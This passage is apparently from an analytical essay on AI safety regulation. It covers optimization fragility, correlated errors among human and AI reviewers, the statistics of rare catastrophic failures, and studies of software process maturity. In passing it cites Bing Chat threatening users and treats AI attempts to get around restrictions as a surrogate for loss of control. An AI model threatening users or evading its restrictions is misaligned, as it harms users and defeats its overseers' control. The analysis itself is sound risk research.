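There is a theoretical reason to expect power laws in carefully designed systems. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, models a forest as a square grid in which each site either holds a tree or is empty. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks usually land and wants to maximize the average number of trees that survive. Empty sites act as firebreaks, but each one leaves less room for trees. The best plan is to put firebreaks close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare.

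Most fires in this forest are small, but now and then a spark lands where sparks are rare and the forester has left a huge unbroken patch, and all of it burns. Fire sizes follow a power law even when the sparks follow a thin-tailed bell curve. Carlson and Doyle call this condition highly optimized tolerance. The system is robust to the disturbances its designer expected but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks begin to land evenly across a forest that the forester optimized for a bell curve, large fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest loses more trees on average, but small changes to its layout make little difference.

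The forest model applies fairly directly to safety procedures. Developers who allocate their checks according to past incidents will have many checks where things have already gone wrong and few elsewhere. They will also see a good record most of the time. Carlson and Doyle warn that the forest isn't a realistic picture of any specific system, so it shows one way optimization can produce fragility but not how often this happens.

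The fragility also depends on the designer's goal. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002), Newman, Girvan and Farmer solved a version of the forest model exactly and found that the probability of a fire larger than a given size follows a power law with exponent 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The exponent is 2 for a forest along a line, as in the third model, and 1.5 for a flat forest. With an exponent of 1.5, a 20% cut in scale would lower the probability of a disaster by 28%.

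Newman and colleagues then gave the forester a different aim, which penalised large losses more than proportionally. This shrank the largest patches and removed the tail of the power law. Average yield fell only slightly in a simulated flat forest, from 0.904 of the maximum to 0.888 under the strongest aversion to large losses that they reported. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such a forest would also cope better with gaps in its firebreaks or a change in the sparks.

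This suggests that rewarding fewer incidents on average may encourage the fragile design. A regulator may avoid that design by limiting how far any single failure can spread. A forester who caps the size of every patch doesn't need to know where the next fire will start, and staged releases of AI models work on the same principle.

### Reviews that miss the same things

Developers rarely rely on a single check. Suppose a release goes through K reviews and each misses a given defect with probability p. If the reviews are independent, all K miss the defect with probability p^K. With a 10% miss rate, three reviews let through 1 defect in 1,000 and six let through 1 in a million.

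The fourth model adds a shared blind spot. In a share r of cases the reviewers behave like one reviewer, perhaps because they all use the same checklist, so they either all catch the defect or all miss it. In the remaining cases they are independent. The probability that a defect escapes is

rp + (1 − r)p^K.

If each reviewer's miss rate p is 0.1 and the shared part r is 0.05, three reviews let through 0.60% of defects and six let through 0.50%. Adding more reviews cannot lower the escape rate below rp, which is 0.5%. With three reviews, halving r lowers the escape rate to 0.35% and halving p lowers it to 0.26%, both much larger reductions than three extra reviews achieve.

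Safety engineers have used a similar model since the 1970s. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) traces it to a 1974 method from the nuclear industry, which assumes that a fixed fraction β of a component's failures have causes that also disable all its backups. Engineers call these "common cause failures", which are different from Shewhart's common causes of variation. IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, recommends the method. The original version predicts more failures than engineers observe in systems with many backups, and the formula above may also be too pessimistic when K is large.

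*Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment by Rausand, lists the features that make several components fail for the same reason. Rausand says that looking for these features is the same as looking for similarities, and his list includes the same design, software, staff and procedures. Standardization deliberately makes things similar, so it will tend to raise r even as it lowers p.

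The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions side by side and takes the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more.

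The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis all of these shared faults turned up at both universities. In one case, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One possible explanation they gave is that compilers and testing tend to catch slips unique to one programmer but leave misconceptions that many people share. If that is right, ordinary quality control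 would remove most defects, but a larger proportion of the remaining ones would be defects that every check misses.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered only one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded that writing several versions may help less than theory predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

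*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Forty-eight programs, in three programming languages, passed the first tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

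Redundancy still helped considerably. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting corrected the failures of the one very bad program but not those that several programs shared. A second or third check can therefore reduce some extreme failures as well as ordinary ones, provided the failures are confined to one program.

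A check also has to be carried out. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) gave AI agents the same method for fixing software bugs in two forms. Written instructions produced no improvement. When software enforced each step and sent faulty work back for correction, the success rate rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, though models below a certain level of ability did not benefit. They also show mathematically that steps that cannot be skipped turn many silent failures into visible stalls. The results are good evidence that a process can improve routine quality if developers actually follow it, but the experiment tested only ordinary bugs.

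### How large the shared part is for AI reviewers

AI developers increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters how far r = 0.05 is from the truth. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the two error rates are equal, this is the same formula as the fourth model with K = 2 and r = ρ. The shared part r is then simply the correlation, which researchers have measured.

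The correlation between reviewers' errors, r, is usually well above 0.05. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. Using one method of reading the models' internal signals, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three AI models from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. With r = 0.3 and a 10% miss rate, three reviews would let through 3.07% of defects and six would let through 3.00%.

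The formula becomes less reliable with more reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, taking the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The models were wrong about 32% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, while the fourth model, using Kohli's averages, predicts about 127. The actual count was between these two predictions, which is consistent with the complaint that the β-factor method is too pessimistic for systems with many backups. The panel carried about as much information as two independent votes, and judges beyond the fifth added very little.

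Pairwise correlations can also make a group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 models failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen infers that pairwise figures miss a common component, meaning that there are some problems every model fails on. This is the same idea as the rp term, although Chen's inference rests on only 17 problems.

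Evidence is mixed on whether choosing reviewers that differ from each other solves this problem. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of measurement, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models also mattered, and choosing by family did not address them. Better models may not solve the problem either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even across companies. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

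Most of these questions had a known answer, while the questions in a safety review are vaguer. A developer's checks may also differ more from each other than two language models do. An automated test, an exercise with biologists and an outside team's attempt to break the model probably share fewer errors. But these checks may all start from the same list of hazards.

### Ten developers with the same weakness

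The fifth model has ten developers instead of one, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. In one version, their failures are independent. In the other, they all follow the same procedure and have the same gaps, so if one fails, all do.

| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which at least one developer fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Years in which all ten fail | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |
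| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expected number of failures is the same in both industries, but the worst case is very different. Which industry is safer depends on how harm adds up. Uniformity is better if a single failure is already a global catastrophe, because it concentrates failures in fewer years. It is much worse if society can cope with one failing developer by switching to the other nine. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, expected harm is about nine times higher in the uniform industry.

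A common standard might also make each developer safer. Suppose it halves each developer's yearly chance of failure to 0.5%. Expected failures fall by half, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from practically zero to 1 in 200 in any year.

Computer scientists and philosophers have studied a similar problem as "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when everyone adopts the algorithm that is most accurate for each user alone, the group's decisions can become worse overall, even without an unexpected shock. This is roughly because a second independent opinion adds information, while repeating the first adds none.

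Kim and colleagues simulated hiring at 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, around 20% received none. The firms tended to reject the same people even though they used different models, so their decisions were not independent.

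Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that decision-makers who shared training data reliably produced more similar outcomes, while sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended on how each user adapted it. It is less clear how much this carries over to safety procedures. By analogy, developers who run an identical test suite would have more failures in common than developers who share only a framework and write their own tests. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions the whole line of argument. It argues that a quick analogy with agriculture shouldn't convince anyone, and questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere.

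Their warning is reasonable for hiring, where applicants can respond to rejection and firms compete for them. The fifth model requires less than the farming analogy does, only that developers' failures correlate and that failing together is worse than failing separately. The second condition is harder to establish for AI, because a single developer might be enough to cause the most feared accidents.

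### Procedures that look for new failures

Procedures look weak in the second model because it assumes they don't affect novel failures. The best objection is that a procedure can include a search for such failures. In that model, eliminating the spread from ordinary causes would lower total risk by only about 0.2 percentage points more than the 20% cut did. But if the procedure also found and removed a tenth of the novel failures, total risk would fall by 31% instead of 24%. If it removed half, total risk would fall by 62%. So as long as novel failures are most of the risk, even an unreliable search for them reduces risk more than perfect consistency does.

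Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers analyse their backup systems for causes that could disable several parts at once, then change the design to remove those causes or make them less likely. The designers don't rely on chance to make the backups fail differently. Knight and Leveson thought that software might need equivalent techniques.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader method called systems safety. The analyst starts from the losses the organisation wants to avoid and works back to the conditions that could lead to them, including management and working practices. This can reveal accidents in which every component meets its specification, which component tests would miss. The paper also argues that many disasters that looked like freak events involved hazards that somebody had known about but nobody had acted on. In those cases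 the second source is novel only to the decision-makers, and a procedure that gets warnings to them could shrink it without discovering any new hazards.

They also acknowledge that the behaviours analysts assume a system could show may be only part of what it can do, and that organisations often get a false sense of control by multiplying together small probabilities for separate components. In the fourth model, for example, six independent reviews would let through one defect in a million, but a 5% shared part raises this to one in 200.

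Developers who follow a standardized search can also share blind spots. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10% chance of finding a particular novel hazard, and whoever finds it tells the others. If all ten search in the same way and find the same things, the industry's chance is still 10%. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. With these probabilities in the second model, and assuming the shared warning is enough for every developer to remove the hazard, total risk falls by 31% with identical searches and 73% with independent ones. This favours rules that require every developer to search and report what it finds, but leave the method open.

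## Why effects on rare failures are hard to measure

Past records provide little evidence for choosing between these models because the failures are rare. A procedure that prevents catastrophes and one that has no effect on them may both be followed by years without one.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5%:

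(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After n trials with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the limit p, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without a disastrous complication.

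Five AI developers that get through a year without a catastrophe provide five developer-years of evidence. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with each developer having up to a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe every year (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Five years without a catastrophe at ten developers would lower the limit to about 6%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years with ten developers.

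Counting smaller units, such as conversations, doesn't help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe reduce the upper limit on the catastrophe rate to 3 in a billion per conversation, but if users have a billion conversations a week, that limit still allows an average of three catastrophes a week.

The 45% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk that one should draw from a year without failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with other evidence, and warns that cautious 95% limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. With AI, people disagree much more about the other evidence than about the arithmetic.

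### Comparing developers with and without a mandate

Now suppose an experimenter puts half of all developers under a process mandate and wants to know whether it halves the rate of some event. If the mandate does nothing, each event is equally likely to happen in either group. If it halves the rate, only a third of the events will happen in the mandated group. The experimenter has to tell a probability of 1/2 from one of 1/3, much like someone checking whether a coin is fair. Using a two-sided test at the 5% level, with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real halving), the number of events needed is

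N = [1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)]² / (1/2 − 1/3)² ≈ 68.

About 45 of these catastrophes would be in the group without the mandate. If catastrophes happen once per 100 developer-years, each group needs about 4,500 developer-years. The table shows how long the study would take with five developers in each group.

| Event | Effect of the mandate | Events needed | Length of study |
|---|---|---|---|
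| Ordinary incident, once a month per developer | Halves the rate | 68 | 9 months |
| Catastrophe, once per 100 developer-years | Halves the rate | 68 | 900 years |
| Catastrophe, once per 100 developer-years | Cuts the rate by 90% | 9 | 160 years |
| Catastrophe, once per 100 developer-years | Doubles the rate | 68 | 450 years |

Data from the same ten developers could show an effect on routine incidents within a year, but it would take centuries to show one on catastrophes. The last row matters for the backfire hypothesis because a mandate that doubled the risk of catastrophe could stay in force for a very long time before anyone noticed the increase in the record.

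Measurement is even harder in practice because mandates usually apply to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Comparing the years before and after a mandate would not separate its effect from that of more capable models. In a 2019 presentation of the Transportation Research Board study, Coglianese counted it an advantage of management-based rules that regulators can use them when outcomes are hard to measure. Regulators therefore tend to choose these rules where it is hardest to tell whether the rules work.

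### Testing software for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers have had this problem for decades. A common target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per 10^9 hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this target reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

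If a system has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion would give it even odds of running for another t hours. To believe that its median time to failure is 10^9 hours, this observer would have to watch it run for 10^9 hours, or 114,000 years, without failing. Someone who wants to claim a median of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing has to have more or less believed the claim before the test.

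Frequent faults appear first, so rare failures remain hard to measure even when developers fix faults as they appear. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

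In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years on average for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also point out that experiments can compare methods only where failures are frequent enough to observe. A method that does worse on those failures might do better on very rare ones. A trial showing that one review procedure catches more ordinary bugs than another therefore doesn't show which is better at preventing catastrophes.

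They allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. Computers have since become much faster, which makes the exception more useful. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of 10^-9 per run by sampling takes about three billion runs without a failure, which is possible for a small program. If a mathematical proof covers all but one in a billion inputs, no sampling is needed. But both methods assume the tester knows which inputs the program will receive and how often.

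That assumption is weak for a language model that anyone can ask to do anything. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible, but thought the main doubt would then be whether the test set-up and the method for judging the answers could be trusted.

Safety tests of language models can be too small to measure rare failures. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all could still produce harmful output up to about 0.57% of the time on similar prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. The first would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and the second 77% of the time, so passing does little to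 distinguish them. Kaur checked eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Improving the search for failures can provide more evidence than running a larger test. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an adversarial campaign would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single campaign that gets no harmful output would then provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the comparison above. This is a good reason to favour the open-ended and adversarial testing in the EU code, although nobody knows these two percentages for a real campaign looking for a novel failure mode.

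### Why following a procedure doesn't give a number

If testing can't establish a very low failure rate, a certifier can look at how the developer built the system. The avionics software standard DO-178B, for example, concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so it set no numerical requirement and gave guidance on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that certifiers were asking for an extremely low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it.

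A long record of success with the same procedure gives only limited assurance about the next product. If all n earlier products succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or about an 8% chance of failure. This estimate is probably optimistic because it depends on the new product being similar to the old ones, which is doubtful if an AI developer's next model is far more capable. It also depends on the earlier products having reached the required reliability, which is just as hard to verify for them as for the new one.

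Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that following good practice is evidence that software has no faults at all, which they call evidence for the "probability of perfection", because good practice aims to avoid or remove faults. Following it doesn't show how often the software will fail if it does have a fault. They also found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success, and considered it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what reliability a developer may claim for having followed them.

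*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2011 paper for the claim that nobody has attributed a commercial airline crash to a failure of software certified under the avionics standard. Airliners fly enough hours for that record to be meaningful. But software can be dangerous while doing what its designers specified, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading.

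Another option is to avoid depending on an estimate of the failure rate. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. For AI, the equivalent would be to limit what a model can do when its safeguards fail.

### Counting something more frequent

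The most practical response is to count a surrogate measure, a more common event that stands in for the rare one, which can take much less time. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years. To show the same for injury or crash rates, the cars would have to drive only a few million miles without an injury or crash.

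Injury crashes are a plausible surrogate for ordinary fatal crashes, since a car that fails to detect pedestrians will injure some and kill others. But even a perfect injury record would reveal almost nothing about the risk of a cyberattack that takes over a whole fleet, a new kind of risk that Kalra and Paddock also mention.

A frequent event is a valid surrogate for a rare one only if the two share causes and the procedure acts on those shared causes. A correlation between them across firms is not enough. Suppose a firm has 100 minor incidents a year, 80 from careless slips and 20 from staff ignoring warnings, and only ignored warnings ever lead to a catastrophe. A procedure that eliminates the slips cuts incidents by 80% but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Another that halves the number of ignored warnings cuts incidents by only 10% but halves the risk of catastrophe. Anyone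 judging by the incident count would choose the first procedure, even though only the second makes a catastrophe less likely.

A procedure can also affect the rare event in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. In the late 1980s, a US trial gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

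In the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the committee on high-hazard industries cautioned that near misses and similar data may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to serve as enforceable targets, but can still help regulators see what their rules are doing. The same caution applies to injury rates in chemical plants and bug counts in software. An AI model's attempts to get around its restrictions are probably a reasonable surrogate for some kinds of loss of control, because a catastrophe of that kind would likely involve the same behaviour. Its rate of rude or mistaken answers is probably a poor surrogate.

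### Certifying AI systems statistically

Levy and Perl propose that regulators set a required outcome and verify that developers meet it. A regulator would choose an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs for which it must hold, ε. The developer would then have to show, with a certificate, that the system's failure rate within that range is at most δ. Levy and Perl criticise current rules for requiring documentation without saying what it has to prove, and they want future standards to be outcome-based. They would keep existing duties, which the certificate is supposed to help developers meet.

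The example is a car's emergency braking system, with δ set at 10^-9 per hour as in aviation. The tester takes images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, adds random disturbances such as glare, lens scratches or sensor noise, and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each altered image. If those scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses that distribution to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error. The tester then averages the results over many images and adds a safety margin using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from the truth.

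The example is a proof of concept, and the method looks impractical for rates like 10^-9. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance. For a margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100)/(2 × 10^-18), or about 2.3 × 10^18 images. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The rule-of-three approach would need only about five billion trials without a failure.

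The method's assumption of a normal distribution is also a weak point. A probability of 10^-9 lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 1,000 rarely contains anything beyond four. Checking that the sample looks normal therefore can't confirm that the far tail is normal too, and as in the power-law model, estimates of how common catastrophes are depend largely on the assumed shape of that tail. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure when language models faced typing errors. That is impressive for ordinary reliability, but the error is more than a million times larger than 10^-9.

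Levy and Perl say that the certificate does not cover inputs unlike those tested, "black swan" events or deliberate attacks, and that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness even within the tested range. They suggest a monitor that detects when conditions leave that range and switches to a safe fallback, such as stopping the car. This is sensible where the monitor can recognise unfamiliar conditions and a safe fallback exists, but an AI agent halfway through a long task may not have one.

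Statistical certification could still work well for failures that happen once in a thousand or ten thousand uses, and an outsider could repeat the test to check the claim. For those failures, it is probably better than a process mandate. Certification would mostly reduce routine variance.

### Who has to prove what

Neither side in a debate over a mandate can prove its case statistically, so whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose. Opponents can ask for evidence that the mandate prevents catastrophes, and supporters can ask for evidence that catastrophes won't happen without it.

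*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against setting the evidence bar too high. The available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and companies decide much of what the public learns. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A record of past successes can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the exact form of the rule of three, nine successes rule out only failure rates above 28%, at 95% confidence.

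They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They argue that a lack of information can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce that information. Their 15 goals for regulation include registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Without such duties, companies have an incentive not to write dangers down, since lawyers could use the documents against them in court.

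On the other side, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), quoted by Casper and colleagues, argues that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, reject estimates of the risk from human-level AI because no past data exist to calibrate them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because the 2024 paper also supports a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain, however, that it gives regulators no particular role in these.

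Casper and colleagues say the burden of registering too many developers is some extra paperwork, which is "practically negligible" next to the risks. That is plausible for registration, but less so for mandatory tests and reviews, which can divert effort. False comfort is a separate harm, as in the backfire hypothesis. Littlewood and Strigini, who don't want to exempt software from scrutiny, warned in 2011 against retreating into compliance-based schemes that give people little incentive to learn.

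Casper and colleagues have the better argument on reporting duties, which are fairly cheap and can reveal how failures happen. But reports won't settle whether a mandate makes catastrophes rarer, because measuring that would still require observing dozens of catastrophes. Reports can supply surrogate data, which stand in for data on catastrophes themselves.

Regulators could learn more by testing the procedures directly. They could give reviewers some models with planted faults and some without, then count the faults each procedure catches and the false alarms it raises. Such a study could produce results in months. But someone has to think of a fault before planting it, so the study would measure performance on novel failure modes only to the extent that neither the reviewers nor the people who wrote their checks had thought of the same faults.

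## Studies of software process improvement

Software teams record thousands of defects, so researchers can measure how better procedures affect ordinary failures and some fairly serious ones. Much of this research uses the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a rating scheme from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The CMM grew out of the work of Watts Humphrey, who adapted ideas from manufacturing, where Deming and others had long argued that better processes make better products.

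### The five levels

Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, describe the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | How the organisation works |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc. Procedures may exist, but teams don't use them uniformly |
| 2 | Teams repeat the same procedures, with limited training and few written standards |
| 3 | The organisation defines its standards and makes training mandatory |
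| 4 | It also measures its processes |
| 5 | It also improves them continuously |

Each level has its own "key process areas", such as keeping track of every version of the code or monitoring projects against their plans. An organisation moves up when assessors find that it does most of what the next level requires. A rating therefore describes how people work and does not guarantee a particular defect rate, so a customer who demands a certain level is imposing a process mandate. The written policies and procedures that Article 17 of the EU's AI Act will require are probably closest to level 3.

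### Ordinary quality

Higher maturity levels generally go with better software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from one large IT firm and found that those developed with more mature processes had higher quality. The procedures took extra effort, but the improvement in quality saved more, so products took less time and work overall.

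Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, studied about 33 products that an IT company's systems integration division developed over 12 years. They measured quality during development, at customer acceptance, and in production, once the product was in use. Higher process maturity was associated with higher quality at every stage. Products with higher quality in development also tended to have higher quality later. The direct effect of maturity was least certain in production, where one estimation method gave a one-sided p-value of 0.058 and another gave 0.036.

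Disciplined procedures also make programmers' results more alike. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, used data from courses in which professional programmers moved from ad hoc work to increasingly disciplined methods. The best quarter of the programmers improved more than twofold and the worst quarter more than fourfold. If, hypothetically, the two groups began with 10 and 40 defects per thousand lines of code, twofold and fourfold improvements would leave them with 5 and 10, shrinking the gap from 30 to 5. Some of this narrowing could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly at first tend to do better next time anyway. But it's what one would expect if procedures reduce routine variance.

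Paulk also found that people can follow a procedure consistently and still do it badly. Programmers might review every piece of code but read it faster than the rate recommended for an effective review. An auditor who checked only that the reviews took place would miss this.

In 2007 Agrawal and Chari reported on 37 projects at four organisations, all rated level 5. Most of the factors that earlier research linked to quality, effort and development time made less difference in these projects. This again suggests that mature procedures make results more uniform, though the study included no lower-level projects for comparison.

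The routine-only and broad-benefit hypotheses both predict all of these results. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which defects the procedures remove.

### Twenty years of defects in one system

The 2012 study by Harter and colleagues is useful here because it records the severity of each defect. It covers 7,545 defects from an inventory management system with 7.7 million lines of code, which one company developed for a major customer over twenty years. The company worked on the system as a series of projects that averaged 175,000 lines and 9.6 months.

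The company rose from level 1 to level 3 in the first twelve years, slipped to level 2 in the thirteenth, recovered, and reached level 5 in the final years. Teams from outside the research site assessed these levels. The company and its customer found 6,190 of the defects in testing before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 in production.

Each defect had one of four severity ratings. Harter and colleagues counted the top two (crashes and serious functional failures) as severe, but not the bottom two (minor and cosmetic errors). They then estimated how the probability that a detected defect was severe changed with the maturity level, controlling for the project's size, complexity and ambiguity of requirements. For an average project, each additional level lowered that probability by 2.7 percentage points in development and 14 points in production.

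The effect varied a lot between projects. The table gives the statistical model's predictions for the share of defects that would be severe at levels 1 and 5.

| Type of project | Development, level 1 → 5 | Production, level 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 63.6% → 52.8% | 80.0% → 26.2% |
| Large | 68.9% → 44.3% | 81.2% → 20.0% |
| Small | 58.1% → 61.3% | 78.7% → 33.2% |
| Complex | 65.8% → 45.4% | 83.0% → 17.4% |
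| Simple | 61.3% → 60.2% | 76.7% → 36.9% |
| Clear requirements | 64.0% → 46.6% | 77.8% → 23.6% |
| Ambiguous requirements | 63.2% → 59.0% | 82.0% → 28.9% |

In development, higher maturity helped large and complex projects considerably but barely helped small or simple ones. Harter and colleagues think this is because large projects need more coordination, which is much of what the higher levels provide.

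In these results, severe defects made up a shrinking share of the defects that remained. The share fell most in production, among defects that had escaped testing by both the company and its customer. This is evidence against the simplest version of the routine-only hypothesis, in which procedures remove the easy bugs and leave the serious ones, because the severe share would then have grown.

However, the development result is fairly fragile. The unadjusted correlation between maturity and severity was close to zero (−0.009). After the adjustments for size, complexity and ambiguity, the one-sided p-value was 0.097, and it fell to 0.03 only when the model also let the effect of maturity differ between types of project. Some adjustment is reasonable because projects at higher maturity levels tended to be more complex, which could hide a benefit. The production result depends less on adjustment,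 since its unadjusted correlation was already −0.15.

### How close "severe" comes to catastrophic

About 60% of the defects counted as severe, so severe defects are not the tail. In the earlier bell-curve model, a release was catastrophic if its severity was more than 4 standard deviations above the average. A category containing the worst 60% of cases would start a quarter of a standard deviation below the average.

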